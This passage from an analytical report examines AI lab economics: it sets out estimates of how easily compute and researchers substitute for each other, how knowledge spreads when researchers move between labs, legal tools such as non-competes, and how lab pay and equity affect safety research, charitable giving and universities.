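Here K is research compute, H is staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and a is a constant for each lab. The elasticity is σ. The frontier-experiments model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so a given amount of compute buys fewer useful experiments as models grow. It adds a term for training compute, T:

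ln(K/H) = a + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

The estimates disagree completely:

| Data or method | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity can't be negative in this theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People and compute replace each other easily according to the baseline result, but hardly at all according to the other.

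The two models lead to different explanations of why labs shifted spending from wages to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so in the baseline model labs spent more on the input whose price was falling, as they would if compute and labor were substitutes. The other model uses the price of one frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. By that measure, labs spent more on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

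Whitfill and Wu see a case for each model. The baseline has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ, and the estimate changes drastically. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, which seems too generous to the baseline. Better algorithms let labs do more with each chip, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental prices. Adjusting compute prices for this lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, which is below 1 and therefore implies complements.

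A bigger problem with the data is that the study had no figures for research compute, so it assumed one third of training compute at every lab in every year. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the frontier-experiments equation, which helps explain why that model accounts for 98% of the variation. The model's estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute.

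Later evidence also casts doubt on a constant ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs in 2024. The ratio was about seven at Z.ai and three and a half at MiniMax. If the ratio also changed over time, either estimate of the elasticity could be wrong.

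The method also assumes that labs choose staff and compute to minimize costs at market prices. But a lab that gets compute from an investor may not pay the market price for it, and a fast-growing lab may be limited by how many recruits it can train and manage, whatever their wages. The study also treats salary as a constant 40% of total pay, although stock awards have become far more valuable.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings "inconclusive". They propose that labs randomly give some teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

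For now the frontier-experiments result seems somewhat more believable, at least for firms trying to build the best model. It would mean hiring can't make up for a large shortage of compute. That could change if small experiments better predicted the results of large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this among the possible ways around compute bottlenecks, along with cheaper experiments and research that needs less compute.

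Compute may also be starting to replace people through AI agents that do research work, a change that the data to 2024 couldn't capture. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic warned in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, Rijo reports. If agents can do much of the research, a newcomer will need fewer expensive people. But the labs with the most compute will be able to run the most agents, so entry could become harder even as payrolls shrink.

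### How knowledge spreads

Researchers who change labs take knowledge of their previous employer's work with them, much of it about what failed. Denain and Wu estimate that a rival that knew exactly what worked could in theory have skipped about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Researchers who remember which experiments failed are therefore valuable, because rivals can't learn this from a released model.

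In practice followers don't save anything like that much. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs. Final runs took a larger share at MiniMax, 22.6%, which looks like a sign of successful copying, but that figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without them it falls to about 12%, close to the other two labs. (That correction goes a little too far, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the total.)

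Rivals can also learn without hiring anyone. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Labs can train on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

Epoch AI guesses that training on a rival's outputs can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold, but probably can't close it. It is more skeptical that copying research ideas helps followers catch up, because the leaders learn from smaller labs too and researchers move in both directions. A follower also needs months to train its own model after learning how the leader's works. The movement of researchers between labs therefore seems to help followers stay close more than it helps them overtake the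 leaders.

### Non-competes, lawsuits and license-and-hire deals

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set period. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule before it took effect. The agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, leaving regulation mostly to the states.

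British courts enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. A year's delay matters a great deal in AI because much of what a researcher knows about current models will be out of date by then.

Trade-secret law still applies in California, and it can protect knowledge of what failed as well as what worked. But a lab can sue over a copied file much more easily than over what a former employee remembers. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain secrets about xAI's models and data centers. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, though xAI could file an amended version.

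Large firms can also acquire a startup's expertise by hiring its staff and licensing its technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided this counted as a merger, even though Microsoft hadn't bought the company. It cleared the deal that September because Inflection's chatbot was a weak competitor.

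In the United States, a non-exclusive license combined with job offers may not trigger the advance notice required for large mergers. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its deal with the chatbot company Character.AI to avoid merger review. Google had rehired the startup's founders in August 2024. In January 2026, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said his agency would also look at such deals.

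License-and-hire deals may reduce competition or increase it. A deal can remove a possible rival even if the company stays in business under the same name. But investors may be more willing to fund a new lab if they expect a large firm to pay for its team should the lab fail. Stricter reviews of these deals would preserve some independent startups but could discourage people from founding others.

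## What does lab pay do to safety research and universities?

Labs, nonprofits and government institutes all do safety research, which involves making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they are dangerous. High pay helps labs hire researchers who might otherwise examine their models from outside, and it gives those researchers shares that gain value when the lab succeeds. It also makes some of them rich enough to quit or to fund outside groups. The effect of pay on universities is harder to isolate, because most of the shift of new PhDs to industry came before the recent pay packages, and labs also offer far more compute.

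### Pay inside and outside the labs

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risks. In August 2026 Anthropic was offering senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, advertised research jobs in 2025 at roughly $250,000 to $450,000.

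Governments pay much less than frontier labs. The UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000 at the top). The general US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 that year.

A well-funded nonprofit can come close to a lab's salary, but it has no shares to offer. Anthropic's average pay of $1.28 million a year probably includes about $450,000 in cash and benefits and roughly $830,000 in stock. A nonprofit that matched the cash and benefits would offer about a third of the total.

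Outside groups have lost prominent people to labs. Evan Hubinger moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, to Anthropic in 2023, and Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, for Anthropic in late 2025. But the UK institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI, despite paying less.

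These cases can't show how much pay matters, because a safety researcher may also join a lab to study unreleased models, use its compute or influence its decisions. METR would make a useful test because its salaries are close to a lab's. If labs still hired most of the candidates METR wanted, shares or access to models would be more likely explanations than salary.

### Shares as a conflict of interest

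Suppose a safety researcher owns $10 million of shares and thinks a model needs another three months of testing. If the delay cut the lab's value by 5%, the researcher's shares would lose $500,000. The researcher might recommend the delay anyway, but few people in other jobs stand to lose so much money by giving cautious advice.

Anthropic seems to recognize the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about workers putting money before the mission. Fore, citing Axios, writes that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they wouldn't be happy. Anthropic probably learns little from the question, because most candidates can guess the answer it wants.

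Anthropic deals with the conflict through voting rights. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A trust run by "financially disinterested" trustees can generally choose a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Other employees get a class of stock that carries votes on a few matters but no claim on profits.

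Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, people with billions of dollars in Anthropic stock could override trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the outcome. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which is hard to reconcile with the interview question.

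There is little evidence that shares change people's judgment. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. At the time, employees were waiting to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and they would have lost much of the proceeds if OpenAI had collapsed. But many also trusted Altman or thought the board had acted badly, and signing became easier as more colleagues signed.

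### The OpenAI exit agreements and later departures

The clearest case of a lab using equity to discourage criticism became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left that April and refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times put its value at roughly $1.7 million. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity.

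OpenAI reversed course within days, telling former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In June, OpenAI also promised former staff the same access to share sales as current staff, which mattered because shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can't sell them.

A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It gives much less protection to employees who criticize a lab in public. A stock market listing also weakens a lab's hold over former staff, because they no longer need the company's permission to sell their shares once any restrictions on selling expire.

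Later departures show former staff speaking freely:

- Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.
- The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 for METR. WIRED reported that he had told colleagues of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company.
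- Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times.
- Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the same month. His public letter described how hard it was to let values govern actions.

All four gave reasons for leaving that related to their work. Money from shares may have made it easier to leave, but we don't know how many people with similar doubts stayed to collect the rest of their stock.

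### Anthropic's donation match

Anthropic's program of matching employees' share donations sends very large sums to charity. Early job advertisements offered to give three shares for every one an employee donated, on up to half of the employee's grant. By 2025 new recruits were getting a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. If an employee under the early terms has a $4 million grant and donates the most Anthropic will match, charities get $8 million, made up of $2 million from the employee and $6 million from Anthropic. Under the 2025 terms, the same grant would produce at most $2 million, half from the employee and half from Anthropic.

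*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation match, and cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. At $95 a share, the match would add roughly $53 billion, bringing the total to $76 billion. A match of $2.30 per dollar pledged suggests that around two thirds of the pledged stock comes from people on the older matching terms. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives a headcount of 5,300. The average pledge would then be nearly $9 million per participant, though a few early employees probably account for much of the total.

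The total changes with the share price and was about $70 billion at the $87.64 close on November 23. Most of the money can't reach charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants over time, have no annual payout requirement.

In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg treats the match as a cost to investors. At $95 a share, the match would require about 560 million shares, or 3.3% of the fully diluted total in June. Anthropic pays in Class N stock, which has no votes in most circumstances, so the match gives charities little say in how the company is run.

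Separately, the founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has its own charitable fund. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Giving shares away reduces an employee's personal stake in the company but may not reduce their conflict of interest. Someone who hopes to fund malaria prevention or AI safety with matched Anthropic stock still wants the price to rise, and under the older matching terms, each dollar donated makes four dollars of charitable money depend on that price. The conflict weakens only after the charity or fund sells the shares.

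### How much could reach safety groups?

No reliable estimate exists of how much of this money will go to AI safety. The best-known forecast is $37 billion to $100 billion a year in new philanthropy, but it covers all causes and wealth from several AI companies. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* reports this forecast, citing Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. A critic of large-scale philanthropy quoted in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thinks such estimates could be far too high or far too low.

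Even a small fraction of the $76 billion would be a large sum for safety research. If a tenth went to safety groups over ten years, they would receive $760 million a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, or less than $700 million a year. With $760 million a year from lab shares, nonprofits could in principle employ nearly 600 people at Anthropic's average pay, closing the pay gap that those shares created.

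Groups funded by a lab's employees might be less critical of the lab. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has acknowledged that employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might supply those reviewers. Groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, seem less likely to receive this money than groups that test models or do technical research.

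A nonprofit that expects a donation of Anthropic stock next year has a reason not to publish something that would lower the share price, even if no donor threatens it. Employees who donate may also prefer to fund researchers who already share their views, which would narrow the range of criticism without anyone suppressing it.

Policies differ a lot. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. Transformer found no published policy on donations from lab employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI. (Transformer has its own interest here, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder and one of Coefficient's founders, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic.)

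If groups refused all donations from lab staff, many would depend on Coefficient, which has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. Hundreds of donors choosing separately could make the field more independent, but they would help less if they all gave through Coefficient or if their money depended on one share price. Groups could deal with part of the problem by limiting how much of their budget comes from one lab's staff and by selling donated shares quickly.

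### Where new AI doctorates and professors go

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* used a survey of North American computer science departments to track where new AI PhDs found work. The share taking jobs in industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share going into academia fell from 41.6% to 20.0%. *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 article in Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, put industry's share near 70% in 2020. Most of the shift therefore happened well before Meta began offering pay packages worth $100 million.

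Ordinary pay gaps may still have contributed. A starting researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000, while an assistant professor of computer science in the United States typically earns somewhat more than $100,000 for nine months' work. Over ten years the difference is about $2 million, even without raises or gains on shares.

The best count of faculty departures is old. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin identified 221 AI professors at American and Canadian universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, 41 of them in 2018 alone. Of the 221, 153 left their universities entirely and 68 kept part-time positions. There doesn't seem to be a comparable public count for 2025 or 2026, so we can't say whether the latest pay packages caused another wave of departures.

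### Do departures harm students?

Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Journal of Finance, 2024) tried to measure the damage by comparing AI startups later founded by students from universities that lost more AI professors with those from universities that lost fewer. After professors left, students founded fewer AI startups and raised less money. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the number of student founders fell by about 13% for a one-standard-deviation increase in departures, a large but not extreme difference between universities.

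A declining university might lose both professors and ambitious students, producing the same pattern even if the departures did no harm. Gofman and Jin checked for shocks to particular universities and cities and found them unlikely to explain the results. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors and of specialists in deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. That fits their explanation that students learned less about AI.

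The paper makes a fairly good case that losing professors harms student entrepreneurship. It doesn't show that pay caused the departures, since it measures what happened after professors left, whatever their reasons. Universities also produce more than startups, and some of the professors may have created more value in industry than their former students lost.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, a 2021 study by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, used publication records to track individual researchers. Those with more citations and those working on deep learning were more likely to move to industry, and the influence of researchers' published work tended to decline after they moved. This decline is weaker evidence of harm, because companies keep some of their best results secret and researchers may move after an unusually successful period.

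### Compute, public money and immigration

Access to compute could explain much of the movement to labs that people attribute to pay, since even a professor indifferent to money might leave to train large models. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 works out to more than $7 million a year per employee, nearly six times average pay, although some of that compute serves customers. In *$100K or 100 Days*, a 2024 study of model training on university budgets, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that they could typically use one to eight chips at a time.

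Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) tried to isolate the effect of compute using about 171,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It treated the sudden success of deep learning in 2012 as a shock that made compute more valuable, and compared AI conferences with those in other fields. Large companies and elite universities became more prominent in AI research, while lower-ranked universities became less so. But deep learning also raised demand for researchers, which increased their salaries, so the study can't fully separate the effects of compute and pay.

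A survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives a reason to doubt that compute is the main limit on AI research. *The Main Resource Is the Human*, published in 2023 by Micah Musser and colleagues, asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work. They named a lack of talented people more often than a lack of compute, and academics were almost as satisfied with their compute as people in industry. But the survey took place before ChatGPT's release, and many academics may have chosen projects that suited the chips they had. Compute looks at least as important as pay for people who want to build the largest models, though pay may well matter more for everyone else.

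Public funding affects both safety research and universities. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major source of money for academic computer science, by more than half. Congress kept most of the agency's budget, but uncertain grants make a professor's job less attractive whatever labs pay. American agencies outside the Defense Department allocated an estimated $1.5 billion to AI research in 2021 (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson), less than Anthropic now spends on compute in two weeks.

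Universities are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B work visas, which gives foreign researchers a reason to stay in academia. But in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications, initially for one year. The fee is close to a new professor's annual salary but trivial compared with a lab's pay packages, so it hurt universities more than labs in competing for people abroad. About two thirds of students in American graduate programs related to AI are international, so small changes in immigration rules could matter more than another increase in lab pay.

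### Could high pay help universities?

High wages should draw more people into the field. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen's 2004 paper *The Engineering Labor Market* found that the number of students choosing engineering in the United States responded strongly to expected earnings. The high pay caused by today's shortage of AI researchers could therefore relieve that shortage later. But training a doctoral student takes five years or more and requires professors, so the supply of researchers will grow slowly if labs also hire the professors.

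Students also consider the jobs most of them will get. In a 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, 62% of computing departments reported falling undergraduate enrollment, despite record pay at the top. Worries about AI replacing junior programmers are one likely cause.

Some researchers may also return to universities from industry. They can teach techniques that academics rarely get to use, and savings from company shares make a professor's salary easier to accept. So far, few seem to return. The *AI Index Report 2024* found that people hired from industry made up 13% of new AI faculty in the United States and Canada in 2019 and 7% in 2022. In Gofman and Jin's study, 68 professors kept part-time university posts. Such posts preserve some contact with students, but a professor who spends four days a week at a lab can supervise only a few of them.
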